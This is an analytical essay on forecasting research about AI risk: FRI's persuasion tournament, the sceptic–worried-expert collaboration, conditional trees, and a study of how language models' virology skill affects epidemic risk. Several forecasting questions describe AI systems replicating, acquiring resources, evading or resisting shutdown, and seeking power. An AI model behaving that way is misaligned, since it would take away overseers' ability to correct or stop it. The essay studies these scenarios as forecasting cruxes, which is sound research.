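The first question is a convergent crux even though a "yes" would widen the gap to 14 points, because both experts would become more worried but one would move much further. They can expect to end up closer only because "no" is the more likely answer under the compromise, and a "no" would make the worried expert less worried. The strongest convergent crux in FRI's 2023 project worked in much the same way, so convergence does not imply that the two sides would meet in the middle.

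The expected gap on the first question depends heavily on the compromise probability. If the worried expert is right that "yes" has a 40% chance, the expected gap is 8.7 points, hardly less than the 9 they started with. If the sceptic's 10% is right, it is 6 points. Part of the apparent convergence therefore comes from assuming that each side is half right about the crux.

The second question is divergent because the answer would change only the worried expert's estimate. The sceptic stays at 1%, thinking an attack is unlikely with or without filters. A question like this could still be well worth answering, since the worried expert would learn a lot from it, but it wouldn't help the two experts agree.

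### Causes and signs

FRI asked participants for their forecast "conditional on" a crux coming true. Participants could imagine the same world with only the crux changed and estimate the effects of that change, or they could treat the crux as evidence and infer what else must be true if it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants did the second.

The two readings can lead to opposite answers. A law regulating AI might make a catastrophe less likely, but news that the US government had passed one might be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to force politicians to act. A forecaster who raises their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on hearing the news needn't think the law is harmful.

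Another of FRI's questions was whether developers would build a language model that never describes violence, whatever anyone types, and still performs well at other tasks. A yes would have lowered the median worried participant's forecast from 25% to 8%. The drop may have been so large because the question also required robust theoretical reasons to believe that the model would never fail, which several participants took as a sign that researchers had come to understand language models far better.

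The same ambiguity affects forecasts about uplift. If someone raises their estimate of the chance of an epidemic after learning that models match experts at fixing failed experiments, they might think attackers would use that skill, or they might infer that models this good must have many other dangerous abilities. In the second case, removing the one skill would do little to reduce the risk. A policymaker who treats the difference between two conditional forecasts as the effect of a policy could therefore be badly wrong.

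People may also picture different events when they suppose that the answer to a question is yes. If the question is whether an AI has resisted shutdown, a worried person may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory demonstration that only technically qualifies. Their conditional forecasts will then differ partly because they are imagining different events. More precise wording helps, but a question can't specify everything that would be true if the answer were yes.

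*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay critical of how forecasters report their work, makes a related complaint. It says FRI's project did the best job of the efforts it discusses, but its author still couldn't use the cruxes to update their own picture of the world. A VOI score shows how much someone's view would change, but not why. Readers also need the reasons to judge whether their own views should change.

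### Combinations and conditional trees

VOI and VOD measure one crux at a time, and the scores of separate cruxes don't simply add up. Two tests of AI models might each look informative, but if models that pass one nearly always pass the other, the second result adds little. Cruxes can also matter more together than separately. Someone who thinks a biological attack needs both good advice and practical skill might barely react to news about either one, but react strongly to news about both. FRI didn't ask participants in the 2023 project about combinations, so it couldn't tell how they would respond if several surprising things happened together.

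FRI's Conditional Trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, offers a partial answer. A conditional tree is a diagram of events on the way to some outcome, with a new forecast at the end of each path. FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, usually for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, usually by 2030, that they thought was at least 10% likely and would raise their estimate a lot. Assuming that event happened, they named a second event by a later date, and then a third. The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events as cruxes rather than more likely but duller ones.

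FRI's staff turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, considered each one for about a minute, then spent longer on a shortlist. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The ranking within the shortlist is much less reliable, because none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

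McCaslin and colleagues then chose four high-scoring questions for a survey on combinations:

- whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money;
- whether a panel of experts would conclude that pathogens capable of causing extinction were possible and would soon be feasible at fairly low cost;
- whether AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response would fail to reduce the risk of a repeat;
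- whether developers would shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power.

Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions, and the probability of extinction given each combination. They could see the overall forecast that their answers implied. On average, their extinction estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four answers were yes, and fall to 0.3 times that value if all four were no. They gave a 2.8% chance that the answers to both the pathogen question and the mass-deaths question would be yes, in which case their average forecast would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%.

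The pathogen question is the closest of the four to the dispute over uplift. Of the 2030 questions in the earlier survey, it was the one superforecasters most agreed was informative, though another had a higher average score. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that it may have done well because it leaves out whether anybody would want to misuse the technology. People who disagree about terrorists' intentions can still agree that cheap extinction-level pathogens would be dangerous.

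Answering in such detail may itself change people's minds. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in the survey of combinations, which most of them filled in seven to ten months later. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because one of the eight superforecasters didn't answer the second survey and FRI calculated the 0.94% from the forecasts for the 16 combinations. Most of the rise came from two people, who went from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five didn't move. Those two people may have reacted to events in the meantime or to the work of thinking through 16 scenarios, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

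The method also quickly becomes impractical because each extra question doubles the number of combinations, so ten questions would need 1,024. FRI thought even 16 combinations would be too much work for the worried experts, who answered only a random selection of single questions. The project therefore shows how a few sceptics would react to several developments at once, but not whether those developments would narrow their disagreement with the worried experts.

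## What happened when sceptics and worried experts argued about AI risk for eight weeks?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started measuring cruxes after running a tournament in which months of argument changed few minds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of disasters from causes such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

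The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. They gave 12% and 2.13%, respectively, for an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every possible cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or biological threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

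Rosenberg and colleagues quote several people who thought the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote that team engagement seemed to fall as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, another participant, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. FRI designed its 2023 collaboration partly to test these complaints.

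### Pathogens without reasons

The tournament also had a problem specific to biology. FRI did not collect written reasons for forecasts about catastrophic pathogens because it was worried about information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Explaining why an engineered pandemic is likely may require saying which obstacles have become easier to overcome, which could help someone who wants to cause one.

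Cruxes are much harder to find when forecasters can't see each other's reasons. Suppose one forecaster gives an engineered pandemic a 5% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If they could read each other's reasons, they might discover that they agree about the technology but disagree about whether anyone would use it. With only the two numbers, they know how far apart they are but not why. They also can't correct each other's mistakes, such as an outdated belief about what is technically difficult. So if forecasts about pathogens don't converge, that is poor evidence that the forecasters heard the other side's arguments and rejected them.

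There are ways round the problem, but each has a drawback. Organisers can write the possible cruxes themselves and ask only for conditional forecasts, but they will miss any crux they haven't thought of. They can let a few trusted specialists talk in private, but then everyone else has to accept the result without being able to check it. Or they can keep the questions general, as FRI did when it asked whether a panel would judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible, but two people can agree on the answer to such a question while having quite different obstacles in mind.

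The same caution affected the 2023 project, even though it was about AI. One worried participant argued that researchers could reach superintelligence by cleverly combining existing methods, but wouldn't go into more detail "in a relatively public setting like this". The sceptics therefore had to judge the claim without its most important details.

### How the collaboration worked

The collaboration ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with 11 people on each side. FRI recruited the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, from tournament participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for their written reasoning and collaborative manner. For the worried side, FRI wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that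 funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours in total and the median worried participant 31, partly because the sceptics did extra preparation. They read essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI might make this the most important century in history, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

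Most of the argument took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked for quick forecasts, with a suggested limit of ten minutes each. FRI then chose four topics for more careful questions, on which participants spent about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes.

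### Who moved, and why

The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though five of them raised their forecasts and only four lowered theirs (a sixth increase corrected a typing error). The two groups' forecasts never overlapped, and at the end the highest among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried participants was 2.4%.

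Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, governments were starting to react, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. At most a few people seem to have changed their minds because of the discussion. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts without debating, so it can't tell how far the worried group would have moved anyway.

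When FRI asked about particular policies, worried participants often expected that seeing them adopted would make little difference to their forecasts. Surprisingly, a few then changed their forecasts a lot within weeks because politicians were paying attention to the issue. This is a problem for the method, because the value of a crux depends on people knowing how they would react to an answer.

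### The cruxes

The table shows some of the questions, all about events by 2030. The last column gives the expected share of a person's uncertainty about an existential catastrophe that learning the answer would remove. All figures are group medians.

| Question | Chance of yes (worried, sceptics) | Forecast if yes (worried, sceptics) | Percent of maximum (worried, sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an evaluator find that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 1.35%, 0.90% |
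| Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 2.43%, 0% |
| Will the tournament's median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | 0.43%, 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100? | 40%, 20% | 25%, 0.75% | 0%, 0.45% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for a year? | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.20% | 2.04%, 0% |

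The question about replication and shutdown was the best convergent crux. The verdict could come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or from a similar evaluator. FRI represented the typical disagreement with a pair of participants, one of whom gave an existential catastrophe a 0.2% chance and the other 22.9%. They could expect the answer to close about 5% of that gap, or roughly one percentage point. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried, while a no would narrow it to about 19.

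The result varied a lot between pairs. With 11 people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs, and some version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of them. It would settle 23% of the disagreement in one pair but increase the disagreement in some others. The worried participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, while others thought it would be slightly reassuring because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch these abilities by 2030.

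The question about lethal technologies, the closest to biology, asked whether a panel of 20 highly accurate superforecasters would give at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. It ranked second among the sceptics' cruxes by raw value of information, although the question about replication and shutdown ranked above it as a percent of maximum. Its value to the median worried participant was zero. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely mainly because they believed killing everyone would be so hard, so a technology that made it easier would weaken one of their main arguments. The worried participants tended to assume that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way to do it, so they had less to learn from the existence of any particular weapon.

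In disputes about uplift, someone who wants to persuade sceptics might reasonably show them that dangerous biology is getting easier. But an expert who is mostly worried about AI systems that pursue their own goals could be unmoved both by that evidence and by evidence that the biology is hard.

Each side's most valuable question about events by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The worried group would learn most from AI safety researchers changing their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their views at all. That question was the most divergent crux in the project and would be expected to widen the typical gap by about 10%. This may be partly tribalism, but Rosenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of strong new evidence, which would make it reasonable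 to react more to one's own side. One sceptic said that if the safety researchers' thinking wasn't convincing now, there was little reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

Some popular topics had no value for the median person on either side. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and whether AI would become a more partisan issue.

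### Four explanations for the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) considered four explanations for why the two sides disagreed so much. One was that they hadn't engaged properly with each other, as critics of the tournament had suspected. The evidence against this is fairly good. In a survey at the end, each side gave the best arguments for both positions, and the two sets of answers mostly matched. Both sides wrote, for example, that sceptics think extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. A reader who commented on FRI's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried side's case omitted the first argument on the worried side's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. It is also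 easier to repeat most of an opponent's points than to see why the opponent finds them convincing.

No single question about what would happen by 2030 explained much of the disagreement, because the two sides' forecasts mostly stayed apart even when both assumed that the same event had happened. Assuming that an evaluator had found models able to replicate and evade shutdown, the median worried participant still gave a catastrophe a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. The difference between the two forecasts is about the same as it was at the start, although the worried figure is now 25 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times.

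The two sides' longer-term expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both were confident that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with the median worried participant giving this an 88% chance and the median sceptic 90%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said "never". Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

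The estimates were also closer together when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the human population and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
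| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

FRI reported that the worried group gave bad outcomes a 40% chance over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave them 30%. These figures are strikingly close, but the two sides may have been thinking of different outcomes on the list, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years. A sceptic who expects trouble in the 2600s will also probably want different policies now from someone who expects it in the 2040s.

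The detailed answers are more useful for a dispute about biological weapons. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the worried group and 0.02% among the sceptics, a 600-fold difference. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference. The sceptics gave human misuse of AI a 4% chance of causing a large fall in well-being, slightly higher than the worried group's 2%. People who disagree greatly about whether AI will turn against humanity may therefore be much closer on what humans will do with it, and a dispute about uplift needn't involve their whole disagreement about AI risk.

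The last explanation was that the two sides reason differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while worried participants thought it was the claim that humans would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent.

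One worried participant described this as a difference in what people multiply. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, multiplying them gives about a 3% chance of extinction. If survival requires three independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, multiplying them gives about a 51% chance of survival, which leaves a 49% chance of extinction. Both calculations are correct. The disagreement is over whether safety or disaster is the default, which a forecasting question about 2030 can't easily settle.

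The evidence for this explanation is the weakest of the four. It rests mainly on FRI's reading of what participants wrote and said, and the project did not test their reasoning on other subjects. Some of the differences also existed within the groups. FRI asked everyone how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year by 2070. Ten people said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The worried group split six to five in favour of lower risk. Some participants thought such growth would show that humans could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

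### Objections

FRI chose only 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed, so the two groups' medians don't necessarily reflect what AI experts or superforecasters generally think. The question rankings are also uncertain. FRI's analysis found that many questions weren't reliably better or worse than others, though a few of the highest-ranked ones were reliably better.

Another concern is that staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder, recommended many of the worried participants, and its researchers had the final ruling on several questions. FRI had good reason to ask for recommendations, since critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could make a strong case for AI risk. But the recommendations probably produced a worried group that was unusually committed and articulate, and its members may be harder to persuade than typical experts with the same forecasts.

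The sceptics put in far more hours than the worried group and still hardly changed their forecasts. The difference in hours would be a more serious problem if the sceptics had been the ones who did little work. The worried participants may have spent too little time on the sceptics' case, but their forecasts changed more.

The wording of the questions caused more trouble. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown (instrumental convergence). Yet a question about whether researchers would publish four examples of this had no value for the median participant in either group. One participant said the answer depended so heavily on who judged the examples that the forecast was essentially meaningless. Longer thought could also reverse a result. When the worried group spent ten minutes forecasting the chance of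 catastrophe if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030, their median estimate was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

Readers also disputed FRI's statement that the worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter objected that this can't be called a general difference in worldview until someone checks whether the same people argue that way about other subjects, which FRI had listed as a question for future research. Another thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nothing like AI extinction has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, and the explanation will probably be theoretical. A third replied that long arguments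 about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them, and that anyone who relies on such an argument should worry if it fails to persuade people chosen for their accuracy.

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's online catalogue entry *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The article's subtitle refers only to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 report's subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

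### How the forecasts have held up

In replying, the third commenter assumes that superforecasters are good at forecasting AI. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence on this, because 38 of its short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

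Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Language models scored much higher than participants had predicted on three standard tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. On average, they had given a 9.7% probability to the AI outcomes that happened, while specialists had given 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki. Participants also predicted when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Specialists predicted 2030 and superforecasters 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

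This should reduce people's confidence in the sceptics' timelines. The sceptics in the 2023 project, most of them superforecasters from the same tournament, often argued that dangerous AI would take longer to arrive than the worried experts thought, and FRI found that timing was one of the main sources of disagreement. But the specialists were wrong too, and forecasting test scores is very different from forecasting extinction. A sceptic could accept having been ten years off on the Olympiad and still think that killing everyone is extremely hard.

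FRI expects most of the 2023 cruxes to resolve in 2030. One of them, like the Olympiad forecast, concerns AI's progress in mathematics. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, a problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list that was still unsolved in 2023, or the Collatz conjecture. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was to decide whether prompts to an AI system had produced the key pieces of the solution.

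The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant only 10%. Neither side thought it would much affect the risk of catastrophe. It had no value of information for the median sceptic, and the worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. FRI's measure suggested that learning the answer would push the two sides very slightly further apart. These were ten-minute forecasts, however, and people may react more strongly to such a result than they expected, as some worried participants did to the policy news of 2023.

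## What did biosecurity experts say would raise their estimate of the risk?

The cruxes of 2023 were mostly about AI systems that pursue their own goals. FRI later ran a separate study on uplift, which concerns what people might do with AI. FRI asked specialists how much particular abilities of language models would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

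The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes itself as the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Its participants were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, 11 in biosecurity only, and eight in wet-lab biology only. Most had a doctorate, nearly half had studied some branch of biology, and about a quarter had studied medicine. The superforecasters' track records were in geopolitical forecasting.

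Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it under thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a specified ability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's short memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the forecasts assume that models reached the ability in the first quarter of 2026. That would give someone who wanted to misuse it nearly two years before 2028 began.

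The median expert put the annual risk of the epidemic at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' results were similar. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% if the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, and 14% if it stayed at 1.5%.

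### Agreement between the groups

Specialists and generalists gave similar estimates, which is a little surprising because specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters about every cause of extinction.

The 2023 project had tried to find questions that divide two camps. This study couldn't do that with experts and superforecasters, because the two groups agreed. Any large disagreement must have been within each group, where a median doesn't show it. FRI put a 95% confidence interval around the experts' medians, but this only indicates how precisely 46 people's answers estimate the median opinion. It can be narrow even when the highest and lowest opinions are very far apart.

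The individual forecasts may well have been far apart. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later FRI survey of 77 people in which the median baseline was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%.

If news about a model led one person at each of those two points to multiply their estimate by five, the estimates would rise to 0.025% and 5%. The gap between them would grow from about one percentage point to about five. One person would now see an urgent problem, while the other would still think an epidemic was extremely unlikely. The median can therefore rise fivefold while the dispute gets worse.

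The breakdown by expertise does little to show who disagreed with whom. Only eight experts worked in wet-lab biology without also claiming expertise in biosecurity, and the median of eight answers is the midpoint of the middle two. A difference between biologists and biosecurity specialists would have to be very large to be reliable.

### The capabilities as cruxes

Each of the thirteen scenarios is a candidate crux. The VCT result got most of the attention, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that several other capabilities also raised the median expert's risk estimate to 1.5%.

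Different abilities could have the same effect on estimates for at least two reasons. Participants may have treated each one as a sign that models had become very good at biology. In that case, someone who had already raised their estimate after one result should barely raise it after the next. Or participants may have had a rough sense that a dangerous new capability multiplies the risk by about five, and applied it to any capability that sounded dangerous enough. Either way, a government that could afford to run only one of these tests couldn't use the medians to choose which.

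One scenario came much closer to uplift in the strict sense. FRI asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%, or only 0.4% if certain safeguards were also in place. (Another version of the scenario assumed that a tenth of non-experts could do it.)

So the median expert was slightly less worried by novices who could make a virus than by a model that did well on a test. This looks backwards, because a model that answers questions well might still be useless to a novice in the lab, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that the help worked. Perhaps participants reasoned that influenza is only one virus, and that many versions of it wouldn't cause a deadly epidemic, while a model that could troubleshoot virology in general would help with much more. But with 46 participants, the difference between 1.25%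 and 1.5% could also come from a few people answering slightly differently, so it doesn't support a strong conclusion.

The influenza forecast is low even though the scenario removes one of the sceptics' main objections. The median expert gave a 1.25% chance of such an epidemic in 2028, so that expert must have seen obstacles besides laboratory skill.

By FRI's own measure, the VCT question was probably a weak crux when participants answered it, because most of them didn't expect a model to match the team until after 2030. For example, a forecaster might hold the two median views, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models reach the threshold, and think there is a 5% chance that they will reach it by early 2026. That person's forecast if models don't reach it must be 0.24%, and learning the answer would remove only about 3% of their uncertainty about the epidemic. The VCT result was still a warning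 sign for this person, because it raised their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that many older tests of scientific ability ask AI models for textbook facts, which misses much of what makes laboratory work hard. When an experiment fails, researchers usually show a colleague a picture of their cells, explain what they did and ask for advice. SecureBio wanted to measure whether a model could give that advice.

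SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a conference, who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged nearly six. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed any that they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, along with closely related ones, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

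SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the specialties they had named, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because o3 answered the whole test and each virologist answered only a part. On the same questions, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked at the 81st percentile.

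Experts averaged 22% on questions in their own fields, which might make a reader doubt the answer key. SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual virologists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models may be better at it because they are trained on papers, forums and patents from across the whole field. SecureBio also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and it isn't obvious which was right. Still, a good guess at what most specialists would advise is probably useful to someone with a failed experiment.

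This also explains why FRI set its threshold at the level of a team. People who work together can pool what they know and correct one another, so a good team should be harder to match than a typical member. FRI used the best of five teams for its comparison.

### Why a test score might matter

The argument for taking such a score seriously is that untrained people get stuck on troubleshooting. Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the FRI study, said in the article carried by Wish Pittsburgh that safety experts had long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups. With AI, he said, the expertise needed to cause a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people."

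A sceptic can object that a person needs a fair amount of skill to get far enough to face such a question, let alone to describe the problem properly. SecureBio partly concedes this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems where virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. It also says that the test doesn't measure hazard as such, since virologists use all of these techniques every day for ordinary research.

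*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, distinguishes three groups of users. Non-experts can get information from a model but still lack practical skill. Experts in neighbouring fields can use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the field itself mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Two forecasters could agree with this description and still react very differently to the VCT result. One who expects an attack to come from amateurs might see only a modest change in risk, while another might worry about a trained biologist from a neighbouring field who already has the practical skill and lacks only the advice.

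Many working virologists seem to have been sceptical. *Virologist Opinions*, which is based on interviews with some of them, reports that they were doubtful about AI's current performance in their own research, and even more doubtful that general-purpose models could help novices write detailed experimental plans. Many also said they were unsure and expected their opinions to develop as they became more familiar with AI. The interviewees weren't FRI's participants, but their doubts suggest why a biologist might have thought the VCT threshold was far off.

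### The missed date

After the survey, FRI and SecureBio tested whether models had already reached the threshold. By April 2025, o3 had matched the best team. Only two to four months earlier, the median participant had predicted that this would happen after 2030, so the forecast was off by more than five years. FRI thinks models had probably also reached a second of the thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long-answer questions about creating biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

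Models had already overtaken individual virologists when FRI sent out its questions. According to SecureBio, the first to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 ranked at the 75th percentile. SecureBio, which had built the test, hadn't expected this either.

Unfamiliarity with the technology is probably part of the reason. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had helped with the VCT whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all of them expected large gains. Yet all of the virologists said they weren't using language models in their work at the time. Someone who has never asked a chatbot about a failed experiment has little reason to think it would be good at diagnosing one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters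 also expected the capabilities to take until about 2030.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the missed date as a sign that specialists consistently underestimate how fast AI is progressing in their own fields. One date on one test is weak evidence of a consistent pattern, but the 2022 tournament adds some support, since both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress in mathematics. However, forecasters who expect a capability too late may still overestimate the harm it will do, so their errors about timing don't show whether their estimates of the risk are too high or too low.

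### What their own forecasts implied

Taken at face value, the participants' answers mean that the median expert should now put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%. If anything, the figure should be higher, because o3 reached the threshold almost a year earlier than in the scenario, giving people more time to use it.

FRI doesn't appear to have published a second round with the same 68 people, which is a pity, because it would have been an unusually clean test of whether experts update their estimates as they said they would. The closest substitute is the later survey by Parry and colleagues, whose median baseline of 0.3% came after o3's score was public. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions of the event, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. But it is hard to reconcile with experts in general now thinking the risk was five times as high.

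Experts could reasonably leave their risk estimates unchanged after o3's result. Someone who expects models to match a team of virologists in 2032 will tend to picture a 2032 model doing so, and that model might also plan long projects, direct laboratory robots and rarely make mistakes. FRI's scenario specified early 2026, but a participant could still have assumed that such a surprising result would come with many other surprising abilities. o3 did well on the VCT while remaining, in most other respects, a 2025 model. On this account, the 1.5% forecast was about a model with broader abilities than o3.

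This defence weakens as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Anyone who dismissed o3 because it was good at only one thing would have to reconsider.

A participant might also decide that the test was easier than it had sounded. That could be true, but Kahneman noticed that people make this kind of adjustment only after a bad result. The forecaster from the earlier example started at 0.3%, with 1.5% if models reached the threshold and 0.24% if they didn't. Suppose they now think there is an even chance that the test is too easy to mean anything, in which case they'd return to 0.24%. Their forecast should then be the average of 1.5% and 0.24%, or about 0.9%, which is still three times where they started. To get back to 0.3%, they'd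 have to be about 95% sure that the result was meaningless. It would be strange to be that sure when, a few months earlier, they had said the same result would raise their estimate fivefold.

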